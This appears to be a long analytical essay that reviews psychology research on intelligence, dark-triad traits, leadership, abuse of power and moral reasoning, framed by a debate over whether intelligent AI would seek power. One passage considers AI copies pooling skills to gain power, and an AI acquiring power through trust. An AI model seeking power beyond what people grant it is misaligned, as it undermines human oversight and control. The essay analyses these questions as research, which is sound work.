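Researchers mostly measure Machiavellianism and narcissism with questionnaires. People might rate how much they agree with cynical statements about handling others, or choose between a boastful and a modest description of themselves. One item in the widely used Narcissistic Personality Inventory offers a choice between having a strong will to power and having no interest in power for its own sake. Many studies measure psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist, which the psychologist Robert Hare designed for use with prisoners. A trained rater interviews the person,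 reads their file and gives a score from 0 to 40. Researchers often treat a score of 30 or more as psychopathic.

All these instruments measure a tendency to manipulate people, and someone can have that tendency without being good at manipulation. Michels warns against assuming that people who score high on Machiavellianism tests make careful, complex plans.

### Evil geniuses and compensators

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) tested two opposing hypotheses. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that more intelligent people have stronger Dark Triad traits, perhaps because they can treat others badly and avoid the usual consequences. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that less intelligent people have stronger Dark Triad traits, because they turn to manipulation when they can't succeed in more respectable ways.

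Across 48 samples with 10,313 people, the average correlations between intelligence and the three traits ranged from −0.05 to 0.03. None was statistically significant, and O'Boyle and colleagues rejected both hypotheses. The results varied between samples. For example, more intelligent students were slightly more Machiavellian (0.08), while more intelligent people outside universities were slightly less so (−0.04). The researchers suspect the link could be strong in jobs where success depends on handling people well, but they had no data to test this.

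Michels later pooled 143 studies, including studies of prisoners, whom O'Boyle and colleagues had left out:

| Trait | People | Correlation with intelligence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 34,253 | −0.075 | −0.10 to −0.05 |
| Machiavellianism | 1,901 | 0.024 | −0.02 to 0.07 |
| Narcissism | 2,634 | 0.025 | −0.01 to 0.06 |

Only the correlation for psychopathy is distinguishable from zero, and Michels considers it too small to matter in practice. That is fair for the average person but less so for the extremes. If psychopathy and intelligence were unrelated and both followed bell curves, about 520 people in a city of a million would be at least two standard deviations above the mean on both traits. A correlation of −0.075 would reduce that number to about 330.

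One of Michels's results does not fit the rest. Seven research teams shared their raw data on 966 people, most of whom had high psychopathy scores. The correlation was around −0.1 within most of the data sets, but −0.32 when Michels combined them. Michels suggests that the correlations within samples were weaker because each sample covered too narrow a range. Differences between the samples could also have produced the stronger combined figure. For example, two equally large samples could each have a correlation of −0.1, with SDs of 12 IQ points and 7 checklist points. If one sample averaged 12 IQ points lower and 8 checklist points higher, the combined correlation would be −0.30. An institution that holds more severe offenders could differ from the others in this way for many reasons.

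Michels also used the combined data to look for a curved relationship between intelligence and these traits. If people of high and low intelligence both had more of these traits than people in between, the evil genius and compensatory hypotheses could both be partly true, with their effects cancelling out in the average. Michels found no meaningful curve for psychopathy, but this sample is a poor guide to the general public.

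Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Is IQ related to "dark triad" traits, like machiavellianism, narcissism, and sadism*, found a more encouraging pattern in a sample of 701 people. People with higher IQs were less narcissistic (−0.20) and less sadistic (−0.24), but no less Machiavellian (−0.02). The study's version of the triad replaces psychopathy with sadism, the enjoyment of others' pain or humiliation.

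A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 0.07, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between −0.20 and the near-zero averages for narcissism. Erceg and colleagues could not explain it. One possible cause is careless answering. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on an IQ test and will also appear to endorse about half of the sadistic statements, far more than most people do. A few such participants can create a negative correlation. The effect would be smaller for Machiavellianism, because ordinary people agree with many of the cynical statements used to measure it.

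### The parts of psychopathy

Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*, found an overall correlation of −0.07 between psychopathy and intelligence, close to Michels's figure. The two analyses are not independent, because Michels took studies from the reference list of an earlier version. But Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues also examined the facets, or parts, of psychopathy:

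| Facet | What it covers | Correlation with full IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | Superficial charm, grandiosity, manipulation | 0.14 |
| Affective | Lack of empathy and remorse | −0.16 |
| Lifestyle | Impulsiveness, thrill-seeking | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Antisocial | Rule-breaking and crime | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Boldness (in some questionnaires only) | Emotional stability, social influence | 0.15 |

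More intelligent people appear to be slightly more charming and manipulative but slightly less callous. These two correlations nearly cancel, so when the researchers combined the traits into one factor, its correlation with intelligence was 0.01.

The result for callousness is better supported than the result for charm. The affective facet also correlated negatively with verbal scores (−0.18) and non-verbal scores (−0.12). The interpersonal facet had no significant correlation with either, and Michels found it unrelated to intelligence. Boldness likewise correlated significantly only with full IQ. Critics question whether boldness belongs in psychopathy, since a calm and persuasive person may be decent.

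Some of the overall negative correlation probably reflects the link between low intelligence and crime, because many psychopathy tests count past offences towards the score. A man with a long criminal record will score higher regardless of how he feels about his victims. The correlation also seems to differ between the sexes. The earlier version, *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems* (Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell, 2018), found a correlation of −0.19 in samples of women and no significant correlation in samples of men.

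### Self-reports from deceptive people

Machiavellian people are inclined to deceive, so questionnaires that rely on them to describe themselves honestly may measure the trait poorly. O'Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that people may hide manipulative or callous traits, and that narcissists have a distorted view of themselves. They recommend asking people who know the participants instead.

Random error is not the main problem. Michels accepted only tests with a reliability of at least 0.60. Even if both tests in every study had only that minimum reliability, a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as 0.20 × √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.12. That is well above Michels's upper limits for Machiavellianism and narcissism.

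Error that depends on intelligence could distort the measured correlation much more. Suppose Machiavellianism truly correlates with intelligence at 0.20, but more intelligent people see more easily which answers look bad. If people understate the trait by 0.2 SD for each extra SD of intelligence, the measured correlation will be zero.

There are some reasons to doubt that deception has hidden a strong relation. People gain little by lying on an anonymous questionnaire. Raters who use the Psychopathy Checklist do not have to rely entirely on what a person tells them, and studies based on it still find a weak negative correlation. But people can charm raters too, and because raters mostly assess prisoners, they may never see a clever psychopath who stays out of prison. The studies that O'Boyle and colleagues pooled avoid this sampling problem because they excluded prisoners, but they depend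 more on self-report. Both kinds of evidence point to a correlation near zero, despite their different weaknesses.

Behaviour can still reveal something that questionnaires miss. Yamagishi and colleagues used choices in games to identify the few people who were consistently selfish, and those people had high IQs.

### Direct measures of wanting to lead

Research on motivation to lead is closer to LeCun's claim, because researchers ask people whether they want to be in charge and why. Braun and colleagues (2025) describe three motives: an intrinsic interest in leading, a feeling of obligation, and a desire for the personal benefits. People with the first motive want power at least partly as an end, while those with the last want it as a means.

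*Motivation to lead* (Badura, Grijalva and colleagues, 2020) combined 1,154 results from 100 studies and found that the three motives are only modestly correlated and have different sources. A person who dislikes leading may therefore still do it from duty or for the money, and a single score for "wanting to lead" would hide the difference. In the paper's model, several background factors, including cognitive ability, sex and personality, are linked to leadership partly through these motives. This combined result does not by itself show whether clever people enjoy leading more or less than others.

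Psychologists also measure social dominance orientation, a preference for a society where some groups rank above others. This preference is a poor measure of personal ambition, because someone can approve of hierarchy without wanting a high place in it, and an ambitious politician can believe in equality.

Broader personality tests offer indirect evidence. *Is There a "Gifted Personality"?* reviews earlier research and finds only two of the five main personality traits reliably linked to intelligence. More intelligent people tend to be more open to ideas and experiences (correlations of 0.25 to 0.33) and slightly less prone to anxiety and other negative emotions (−0.10 to −0.15). Neither trait has much to do with wanting power. Michels adds that honesty-humility, a trait from a newer six-part model, is unrelated to cognitive ability. People low in honesty-humility tend to score high on all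 three dark traits, and some researchers consider low honesty-humility the core of the triad.

*Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology* (Colom and Shih Ma, 2024) found a contrary result in 299 Spanish students, most of them women. Those with higher general ability tended to be less agreeable, with a correlation of −0.24. But disagreeable people are often blunt or competitive without wanting power, and one student sample should not count for much against reviews of many studies.

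Broad traits may also hide links between intelligence and the narrower traits within them. Extraversion, for example, includes both sociability and assertiveness, but only assertiveness is close to a wish to take charge. In a study of German adults, *Relationships between Personality and Cognitive Ability*, narrow facets explained more of the differences in ability than the broad traits did. Intelligence could be linked to assertiveness and sociability in opposite directions, as it may be with charm and callousness, and so have little overall link to extraversion.

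### Power as an end and as a means

Overall, the data support LeCun on the narrow question of whether intelligence itself produces a strong desire to dominate people. If it did, we would expect a clear positive correlation between intelligence and at least narcissism or Machiavellianism, and large reviews do not find one. The evidence is less complete than his "not at all" suggests, because it comes mostly from studies of related traits and from people describing themselves.

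Whether someone actually seeks power depends on more than taste. As a simple model, suppose a person tries to gain a powerful position when

p × (E + M) > c

where p is the chance of success, E is how much the person values power as an end, M is the value of what it would bring, and c is the cost of trying. Suppose two people have no taste for power, so E is 0 for both. A senior post would bring each of them benefits worth 100, and competing for it would cost 20 in effort and risk. If the less able person has a 10% chance of winning, the expected gain is 10, and it isn't worth trying. If the more able person has a 50% chance, the expected gain is 50, and it is. A questionnaire about the love of power would give them the same score.

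Clever people often have more to give up, which may be why many of them don't compete. If the more able person would have to abandon research she enjoys, her cost c might rise from 20 to 60, and she would stay in the laboratory. LeCun's remark that many brilliant problem-solvers have no desire to be anyone's boss fits this explanation as well as his own. But if the reason is c rather than E, they would hold back only as long as they found the research more attractive than the post.

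The dark-triad data bear mainly on E. Machiavellianism is a partial exception because it involves a willingness to use other people as means. Its near-zero correlation with intelligence suggests that clever people are about as scrupulous as everyone else, which is mildly reassuring about the methods they would use. But two people with the same scruples can still behave differently if only one of them could expect a coup to succeed, and these questionnaires don't measure what people would do with that kind of opportunity.

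## Who gains power and how they use it

Many people who want power never get it, and some get it without much wanting it. Patel doubts that people gain power mainly through intelligence. When someone asked him to define intelligence, he called it the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The questioner replied that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, closely followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that he had more or less defined intelligence as power. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, and he suspects that extreme power correlates even less with this skill than with height.

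Patel argues that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. A president can give orders because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel infers that training AI systems to be good at coding and similar tasks does little to make them powerful. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than a single AI to outthink the world. But he accepts that AI can seek power, since a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives.

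One reader of Patel's post argued that intelligence can be a strong input to power, even if charisma, risk tolerance and the desire for power matter too, and asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The reader also pointed out that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and transfer its memories. Another reader, on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the post also appeared, added that humans have to bring together people with different abilities, which gives power to whoever directs them. Thousands of nearly identical AI copies, this reader argued, could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social skill and pursue the same goals.

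The point about copies weakens Patel's comparison with lone geniuses, but someone would still have to give the copies access to money, property and legal authority, and people might do so willingly. If power comes from trust, an AI system that proved useful and reliable could gain a lot of power without scheming, and how it behaved afterwards would matter more than its ability to scheme.

### Being chosen and leading well

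The reader's claim that intelligence contributes strongly to power is easier to test, at least in humans. Judge and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, or 0.27 after correction. Their measure of leadership combines whether people emerge as leaders with how effective they are as leaders. The correlation was higher for perceived intelligence than for test scores, perhaps because looking clever helps someone get chosen, or because people assume that whoever is in charge must be clever.

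The evidence that more intelligent leaders are more effective is weaker than it first appears, because researchers usually measure effectiveness by asking colleagues for ratings. In *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) cite a correlation of 0.17 between tested intelligence and effectiveness measured this way. They also argue that the relationship is nonlinear, with ratings falling once a leader's intelligence is too far above the group's.

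Their prediction comes from a theory that Simonton published in 1985. It assumes that people accept a leader who is cleverer than they are, but by no more than about one standard deviation, because beyond that they struggle to follow what the leader is saying. Anyone cleverer than the leader is a potential critic. If Φ(z) is the share of the group scoring below a leader who is z standard deviations above its average, the followers minus the critics come to

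[Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)]

A leader of average intelligence has 34% of the group as followers and 50% as critics. At 1.2 SD above the group's average, a leader has 31% as followers and 12% as critics. At 2 SD, a leader has hardly any critics, but only 14% of the group are followers. Followers outnumber critics by the most at z = 0.5 + ln 2, or about 1.2 SD (18 IQ points) above the group's average.

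To test this, Antonakis and his co-authors collected ratings of 379 middle managers in multinational companies, mostly from their subordinates, and had intelligence scores for 171 of the managers. They assumed the average subordinate had an IQ of about 106, so they expected managers with an IQ of about 124 to get the best ratings. Ratings peaked at an IQ of about 120, which is not reliably different from 124. This rise and fall appeared for eight of the ten leadership styles that people associate with good leaders, but not for the styles they associate with bad ones.

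The evidence for a decline is thin. The managers' average IQ was about 111, and if their scores followed a bell curve, only about 38 of the 171 were above the peak. The ratings also measure how managers came across, which can differ from what they achieved. Antonakis and colleagues mention research in which more brilliant American presidents seemed to perform better in office but had won their elections by narrower margins.

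Even if the decline is real, it depends on the leader being hard to understand. The theory assumes that very clever leaders don't simplify their message, because simplifying would seem condescending to some people and unsophisticated to others. If a leader could explain the same plan differently to each listener, the theory would predict that extra intelligence always helps, though by less and less.

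### Who reaches the top in Britain and Sweden

Studies that follow whole generations avoid the problem of ratings because they record who holds which job. *Childhood General Cognitive Ability Predicts Leadership Role Occupancy* (Daly, Egan and O'Reilly, 2015) used two British cohorts with about 17,000 members in total. The study followed them for four decades, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Can Leadership Potential be Predicted at Age 10?* In the first cohort, 37.3% of people whose childhood cognitive ability scores were one standard deviation above average held leadership positions, compared with 25.4% of those who scored one standard deviation below. In the second, the figures were 27.8% and 15.1%. Children with higher scores also went on to supervise more people, and their education explained part of the link.

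Many of these posts were probably modest, such as running a small team. The best data on the top of the hierarchy again come from the Swedish military tests. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer) linked the scores of 1.3 million men to company records and found 26,000 who had served as chief executives. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked the scores to candidates in national and municipal elections.

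| Swedish men | Cognitive ability above the average man | Approximate IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives of small companies | 0.5 SD | 108 |
| Mayors | 0.68 SD | 110 |
| Members of parliament | 0.84 SD | 113 |
| Chief executives of large companies (median) | 0.95 SD | 114 |

In Swedish politics, ability rose with each step from unsuccessful candidates to council members, mayors and members of parliament. Some economists had predicted that able people would be less likely to enter politics, because they would have to give up better-paid work. The politicians ran even though they had earned more than other people before taking office.

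Family privilege does not explain why council members scored higher than the general population. Their brothers had only 30% of the council members' advantage. Brothers' scores on this test correlate at about 0.49, so we would expect the brothers to have about half of the advantage if parties and voters had looked only at a candidate's own ability, and more than that if family connections had also mattered. Dal Bó and colleagues also found that the politicians' fathers had incomes close to those of a cross-section of Swedish earners.

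These people are able, but not the most able in the country. Almost a third of the large-company chief executives had test scores in the same range as the bottom three-quarters of men. Doctors, lawyers and academic social scientists scored higher than mayors, which fits Patel's remark that "The physicists are not running the world." The academics had some of the lowest leadership scores, which military psychologists gave based on an interview.

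A similar rating was the best predictor of who would run a company. The psychologists interviewed each conscript and looked for willingness to take responsibility, independence, persistence, emotional stability and initiative. The median chief executive of a large company was above 92% of men on this rating, 83% on the cognitive test and 74% in height. Adams and colleagues estimated that the interview rating carried 58% of the weight in predicting who became a chief executive, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. On these weights, an extra centimetre of height was worth a little less than one IQ point. Patel is therefore right that something other than abstract reasoning matters most, but his guess about height does not hold for Swedish executives.

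Ability seems to count for less when ownership decides who runs a company. Founders and heirs who ran their own family's company scored about half a standard deviation lower on the cognitive test than chief executives of companies that no family controlled.

### Why a weak correlation can produce an able elite

An elite about one standard deviation above average may seem hard to square with a correlation of only 0.21 or 0.27. The two fit together because very few people reach the top. The figures that Adams and colleagues give imply roughly 145 large-company chief executives among the 1.3 million men, or about 1 in 9,000. Suppose that success in climbing the corporate ladder follows a bell curve. The top 1 in 9,000 would then be about 3.9 SD above average in whatever mixture of talent, effort and luck determines success. Their average ability would be that figure multiplied by the correlation:

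- 0.21 × 3.9 = 0.82 SD, or an IQ of about 112
- 0.27 × 3.9 = 1.05 SD, or an IQ of about 116

The median chief executive, at about 114, falls between the two.

In the same data, the correlation almost disappears if each man counts as 1 for running a large company and 0 otherwise. It is then only about 0.01 for cognitive ability, because very few able men run large companies, and about 0.007 for height. Patel's claim that extreme power correlates weakly with intelligence is therefore true in a sense, but a correlation with something so rare will always be weak.

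We can use the same model to roughly answer the reader who asked about an IQ of 70. With a correlation of 0.24, which matches the Swedish median, a man with an IQ of 130 would have about a 1 in 2,100 chance of running a large company, compared with 1 in 14,000 for a man with an IQ of 100 and 1 in 115,000 for a man with an IQ of 70. The bell curve may not hold that far out, so the exact numbers mean little. But they show how higher intelligence can make a person more than 50 times as likely to gain power, even though almost no clever people gain it.

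Few clever people reach the top, and only partly because some never try. Adams and colleagues counted the men with a better combination of ability, interview rating and height than the median large-company chief executive. About 18,000 of them had gone into management, more than 100 for each such chief executive. Luck, connections or skills that no test recorded must have set the chief executives apart from the rest. The three traits also account for only about a tenth of the pay premium that large-company chief executives receive.

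Any trait that helps people gain power, including the desire for power, will be more common among powerful people. This supports Perrigo's reply to LeCun that people with an urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power.

### Callous and disagreeable people

If callousness also helped people to rise, selection would fill high positions with harmful leaders. *Shall we serve the dark lords?*, a 2019 meta-analysis of 92 samples by Landay, Harms and Marcus Credé, examined this possibility. People with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. Only men had this advantage, and women with the same tendencies were penalised. Landay and Harms doubt that the average chief executive is truly a psychopath, but they conclude that organisations are failing to screen out men with psychopathic tendencies.

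Even a weak link between psychopathic tendencies and success in rising can matter at the top, for the same reason that a weak link with intelligence can. Suppose the correlation is only 0.07. The top 1 in 9,000 people by success average about 3.9 standard deviations (SD) above the mean, so their psychopathic tendencies would average 0.07 × 3.9 = 0.27 SD above the population's. The share of them with tendencies more than 2 SD above the population average would be about 4.2%, compared with 2.3% in the population. Most leaders would still be ordinary, but a large company or country would be more likely to end up with a leader who had strong psychopathic tendencies.

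Choosing leaders for their intelligence would do little to reduce psychopathy among them. The two traits correlate at only about −0.075, so a group chosen purely for intelligence, and averaging 0.95 SD above the mean, would average 0.07 SD below the mean in psychopathy.

Psychopathic people do not seem to rise by being good at their jobs. *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a newer meta-analysis that linked these traits to worse task performance, less help for colleagues and more harmful behaviour at work. Organisations may promote such people anyway partly because they don't hear about the harm. According to Medical Xpress (2018), employees with an abusive manager tend to find another job instead of reporting the abuse, and the researchers recommend asking a candidate's subordinates and peers about them as well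 as looking at quarterly results.

The difference between gaining a position and filling it well is clearer for narcissism. The meta-analysis *Narcissism and Leadership* found that narcissists were more likely than others to emerge as leaders but were no more effective. Their extraversion explained why they became leaders more often. Groups may be choosing outgoing, assertive people, some of whom are narcissists.

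All these studies leave some doubt about whether the traits came before the power, since holding power might make people more callous or more pleased with themselves. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities*, avoided this problem by measuring the personalities of American students before their careers began, then tracing them about 14 years later to see how much power they had at work. The first study included 457 people and the second included 214, whose co-workers also rated them.

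Selfish, combative and manipulative students gained about as much power as generous and trustworthy ones. The standardised coefficients, which run on roughly the same scale as correlations, were 0.05 and 0.02, and neither was distinguishable from zero. This held for men and women, and in harsh and friendly workplaces. Extraverted students gained more power, with coefficients of about 0.25.

The second study suggests why disagreeable people did no better at gaining power. They intimidated others more, which was linked to having more power, but this was cancelled out by a similar-sized link between helping others less and having less power. Being good at the job and building alliances were both much more closely related to power than intimidation was. However, co-workers rated behaviour and power at the same time, so they may have overrated powerful colleagues' competence.

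Anderson and colleagues also had college grades for 317 people, and the grades did not predict power. Despite the apparent conflict with the British and Swedish results, this is weak evidence against an effect of intelligence, because grades are a poor measure of it. In this sample they correlated at only 0.27 with scores on the SAT admissions test. The participants had also attended selective universities, so they varied less in ability than the public does. If intelligence correlated at 0.2 with power, we would expect grades to correlate with power at only about 0.27 × 0.2 = 0.05. The estimate was −0.10, with a margin of error of 0.11, which does not support the idea that good students rise faster.

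Anderson and colleagues see it as a failure of organisations that disagreeable people rose as often as anyone else. If organisations sorted people by how well they would use power, disagreeable people should end up near the bottom, because they do so much damage at the top.

### What people do with power over others

Able people are more likely to gain power, but character seems to matter much less. It is harder to study whether people use power well, because powerful people differ from others in so many ways. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues dealt with this in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* by assigning power at random.

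In their first experiment, 162 of 478 business students at a Swiss university became leaders, and the rest became followers with no say. Each leader made one anonymous decision that set everyone's pay. With one follower, the default gave 220 points to the leader and 190 to the follower. A leader could change this in the following ways:

- give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20
- gain 50 points at a cost of 60 to the follower
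- gain 150 points at a cost of 180 to the follower (available to only half of the leaders)

Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and the followers then shared the same total loss. Bendahan and his co-authors counted both a larger following and a wider choice as more power. The table shows the estimated share of leaders who took one of the two harmful options:

| | Without the most harmful option | With the most harmful option |
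|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The share of leaders who enriched themselves at the group's expense was twice as high in the strongest position as in the weakest, even though the leaders knew their followers were sitting in the same room.

Bendahan and colleagues explain the increase with a model in which leaders gain from each extra unit they take, but feel discomfort over each unit beyond what others consider acceptable. In the model, power reduces this discomfort by making leaders less sensitive to norms and to the effect on others. The ratio of the leader's gain to the followers' loss was always 5 to 6, so in this model a leader who refused to take 50 points should also refuse 150, unless power had made the harm bother them less.

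Another possible explanation is that power reveals what people were already willing to do. Suppose that taking anything from a follower feels as bad to a leader as losing 80 points. This leader will refuse the option worth 50 points and accept the one worth 150, without having changed. Taking 60 points from three followers may also seem less serious than taking 60 from one, because each loses only 20. The experiment shows that more people do harm when they have more power, but it cannot show whether this is because power changes them, because they have more to gain, or because the harm is spread across more people.

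The second experiment added an explicit norm. Before anyone became a leader, Bendahan and colleagues asked the participants what a responsible leader should do. About 81% chose the default, 16% chose the generous option and 3% chose the harmful one. The 168 leaders knew these results. They then made 15 decisions in three stages. In the second stage, 72 randomly chosen leaders gained two more followers, and in the third they gained access to the most harmful option.

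Power again led to more harmful decisions, most of all among leaders who had high testosterone before the game. Mead (2018) proposes that narcissism explains this result. On this account, power makes people with high testosterone feel more entitled, which leads them to exploit others.

Bendahan and colleagues' hypotheses about individual differences concerned honesty and testosterone, so their main results don't show whether more intelligent leaders abused power less. Other evidence gives little reason to expect this. The task is a version of the dictator game, and more intelligent people do not reliably give more in such games when giving is expensive. Followers also cannot retaliate, so leaders lack the selfish reason for restraint that helps intelligent players cooperate in repeated games.

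Students in a laboratory are also much less constrained than the people in the Swedish registers. A Swedish mayor faces an organised opposition and an election every four years, and a chief executive can lose the job. Able people in such posts may behave well largely because of these checks, and the registers cannot show how they would act without them.

Bendahan and colleagues had measured leaders' honesty with a personality questionnaire several weeks earlier. More honest leaders made fewer harmful decisions at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of gaining power. Choosing leaders by how they treated a single follower would have selected the more honest ones, but many of them would still have done more harm once they had more power.

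## Moral reasoning and moral conduct

Honesty did not protect leaders from the effects of power, but moral understanding might protect them better than character does. Someone who understands why an act is wrong should be less willing to do it. If so, intelligence could improve conduct by improving moral reasoning.

### Great scientists under Hitler

Aaronson offers a historical case for this view. He accepts that some Nazis had doctorates and prestigious chairs, but calls them "mostly mediocrities" who resented first-rate colleagues such as the physicist Max Planck and the mathematician David Hilbert. He considers the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan rare exceptions. In his account, the more moral side won the Second World War partly because its morality attracted cleverer people. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung adds that most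 outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, unlike much of the population. However, Dung rejects the conclusion that a superintelligence would be moral.

Many of these scientists were Jewish, and the Nazi Party did not admit Jews. Suppose that 30 of 100 leading scientists were Jewish, and that 25% of the other 70 joined. Only about 18 of the 100 would be party members. That low share could be mistaken for evidence that brilliance protects people from fanaticism, even if brilliant people who were eligible joined as readily as anyone else.

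For the same reason, the exile of Jewish scientists is weak evidence that intelligent people are more moral. They had lost their posts and were in danger, so we can infer little from their departure about how they would have responded to a regime that welcomed them. The Allies gained a great deal of talent, but largely because Nazi racial policy drove it out, which is a good reason to expect persecution to weaken a country.

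Aaronson's list of exceptions is also too short. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark had both won the Nobel Prize in Physics before they publicly backed Hitler in 1924, and they later led a campaign against "Jewish physics". The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun joined the Nazi Party and the SS, and concentration camp prisoners built his V-2 missiles. Martin Heidegger was among the most influential philosophers of the twentieth century, but Aaronson discounts him as the sort of thinker he would have expected to become a Nazi. If a low opinion of someone's work is enough to exclude them, few cases could count against the claim.

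Eric Schwitzgebel's *Nazi Philosophers, World War I, and the Grand Wisdom Hypothesis* (2020) avoids arguments about which philosophers were great by counting all 179 established philosophers in German universities in 1932. Of these, 58 (32%) joined the Nazi Party or one of its paramilitary forces, compared with an estimated 21% to 25% of all German professors. Among the 157 who were not Jewish by the Nazi definition, the share was 37%. Another 30% of the 157 lost the right to teach, went to prison or suffered other severe penalties, some for their politics and some for having Jewish relatives. The remaining third neither joined nor suffered such penalties, so philosophers evidently did not have to join to keep their posts.

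Schwitzgebel concludes that philosophers were not much less likely than other professors to endorse Nazism, although they may have been overrepresented among those who resisted. He had no intelligence scores, but the philosophers were highly educated and had read a great deal of ethics, and more than a third of those who could join the Nazis did.

Other wars and regimes weaken the pattern further. In August 1914, German academics of all political persuasions welcomed the First World War, as did many philosophers in Britain and France. Planck signed a manifesto denying German atrocities in Belgium, but Hilbert refused. The chemist Fritz Haber, who won a Nobel Prize for synthesizing ammonia, directed Germany's first large chlorine gas attack. Andrei Sakharov helped Stalin's government develop a hydrogen bomb and later won the Nobel Peace Prize for defending human rights. Aaronson himself says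 the world would have been better if A. Q. Khan, who worked on Pakistan's nuclear weapons, had never learned how to build them.

### Measuring moral reasoning

Psychologists have tried to measure moral reasoning directly, so the two steps in the argument can be tested separately. The first step is that more intelligent people reason better about morality, and the second is that people who reason better also behave better.

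Most of this research builds on the work of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who described moral development as a series of stages. At the lowest stages, people think about punishment and their own interests. At the middle, or conventional, stages, they think about other people's approval and about law and order. At the highest, or post-conventional, stages, they appeal to general principles, such as the value of human life, and can use them to judge the law.

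The Defining Issues Test, first published in 1974, replaced Kohlberg's long interviews with a questionnaire. It presents several dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life, and lists 12 considerations for each. These might include whether people should uphold the law and what values should govern how people treat each other. Participants rank the considerations they find most important. The main result, the P-score, is the percentage of a person's choices that are post-conventional, with higher-ranked choices counting for more. Whether the participant thinks the man should steal the drug does not affect the score.

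Kohlberg estimated that moral reasoning correlates with intelligence at 0.30 to 0.50, which is strong for a link between ability and any aspect of morality. But the test requires people to recognise abstract principles in short written statements, which is easier for people who read well.

*Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal-Ability* (Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow, 1995) reports two studies of adolescents in the top 0.5% for ability. These adolescents scored higher on moral reasoning than their average peers and than college freshmen four to five years older. Their advantage appeared to come from verbal ability and not from any of the other traits studied. The researchers found no support for the idea that the Defining Issues Test measures something distinct from verbal ability, and advised including a verbal test in future work.

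If the P-score mostly measures intelligence, then its correlation with intelligence is mostly a correlation between two intelligence tests, and the first step in the argument adds almost nothing. The size of the correlation suggests that this view of the P-score is too strong, at least for ordinary samples. The top of Kohlberg's range is 0.50. If the moral test has a reliability of 0.8 and the intelligence test 0.9, the true correlation would be 0.50/√(0.8 × 0.9), or 0.59. It would be close to 1 if the tests measured the same thing.

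The rest of the P-score may reflect political ideology rather than moral insight. In 1983, the psychologist Nicholas Emler and his colleagues argued that ideology mainly explains the differences between adults' scores, since liberals tend to choose the post-conventional statements and conservatives the conventional ones. The test's developers rejected this. Stephen Thoma and colleagues later used data on people's social and political outlook to defend the distinction between moral judgement and verbal ability. Because that defence relies on political outlook, it is unlikely to persuade anyone who shares Emler's suspicion.

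Derryberry, Wilson and Snyder (2005), in *Moral Judgment Developmental Differences between Gifted Youth and College Students*, compared 97 gifted young people with 140 college students and again found higher moral judgment scores in the gifted group. That group also did better on the ACT, a college admissions test, and on a measure of how complex people's explanations of behaviour are. These other differences make it hard to isolate a specifically moral one. More intelligent people do score higher on tests of moral reasoning, but nobody has settled how much of the difference is about morality.

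### From reasoning to conduct

Some of the evidence for the second step comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience research, in which an experimenter ordered students to give a victim what seemed to be increasingly severe electric shocks. Kohlberg interviewed some of these students about their moral reasoning. Of those who reasoned at the highest stage, 75% refused or quit, compared with 13% of those at the fourth stage or below. The 75% figure is based on only a handful of students, because very few people reach the highest stage.

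Augusto Blasi's *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980) reviewed research linking moral reasoning to delinquency, honesty, altruism and conformity. Overall, the studies seemed to support a link, but Blasi thought this conclusion needed qualifying in each area. *Embracing the Complexity of Moral Action* describes the correlations Blasi collected as consistently small. Similarly, some psychologists expected psychopathic people to show less advanced moral reasoning, but Marshall and colleagues (2017) report mixed support for this idea.

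Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, note that moral judgement explains no more than 10% of the variance in behaviour, a correlation of at most 0.32. Their meta-analysis of 111 studies found that moral identity, meaning how important it is to someone to be a moral person, correlated with moral behaviour at 0.22, and at only 0.17 when researchers observed the behaviour directly. Neither moral judgement nor moral identity is a strong predictor of behaviour.

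Multiplying the two links gives a rough idea of how much intelligence could improve conduct through moral reasoning:

| Ability and reasoning | Reasoning and conduct | Ability and conduct | How often the cleverer of two people behaves better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 52% |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 55% |

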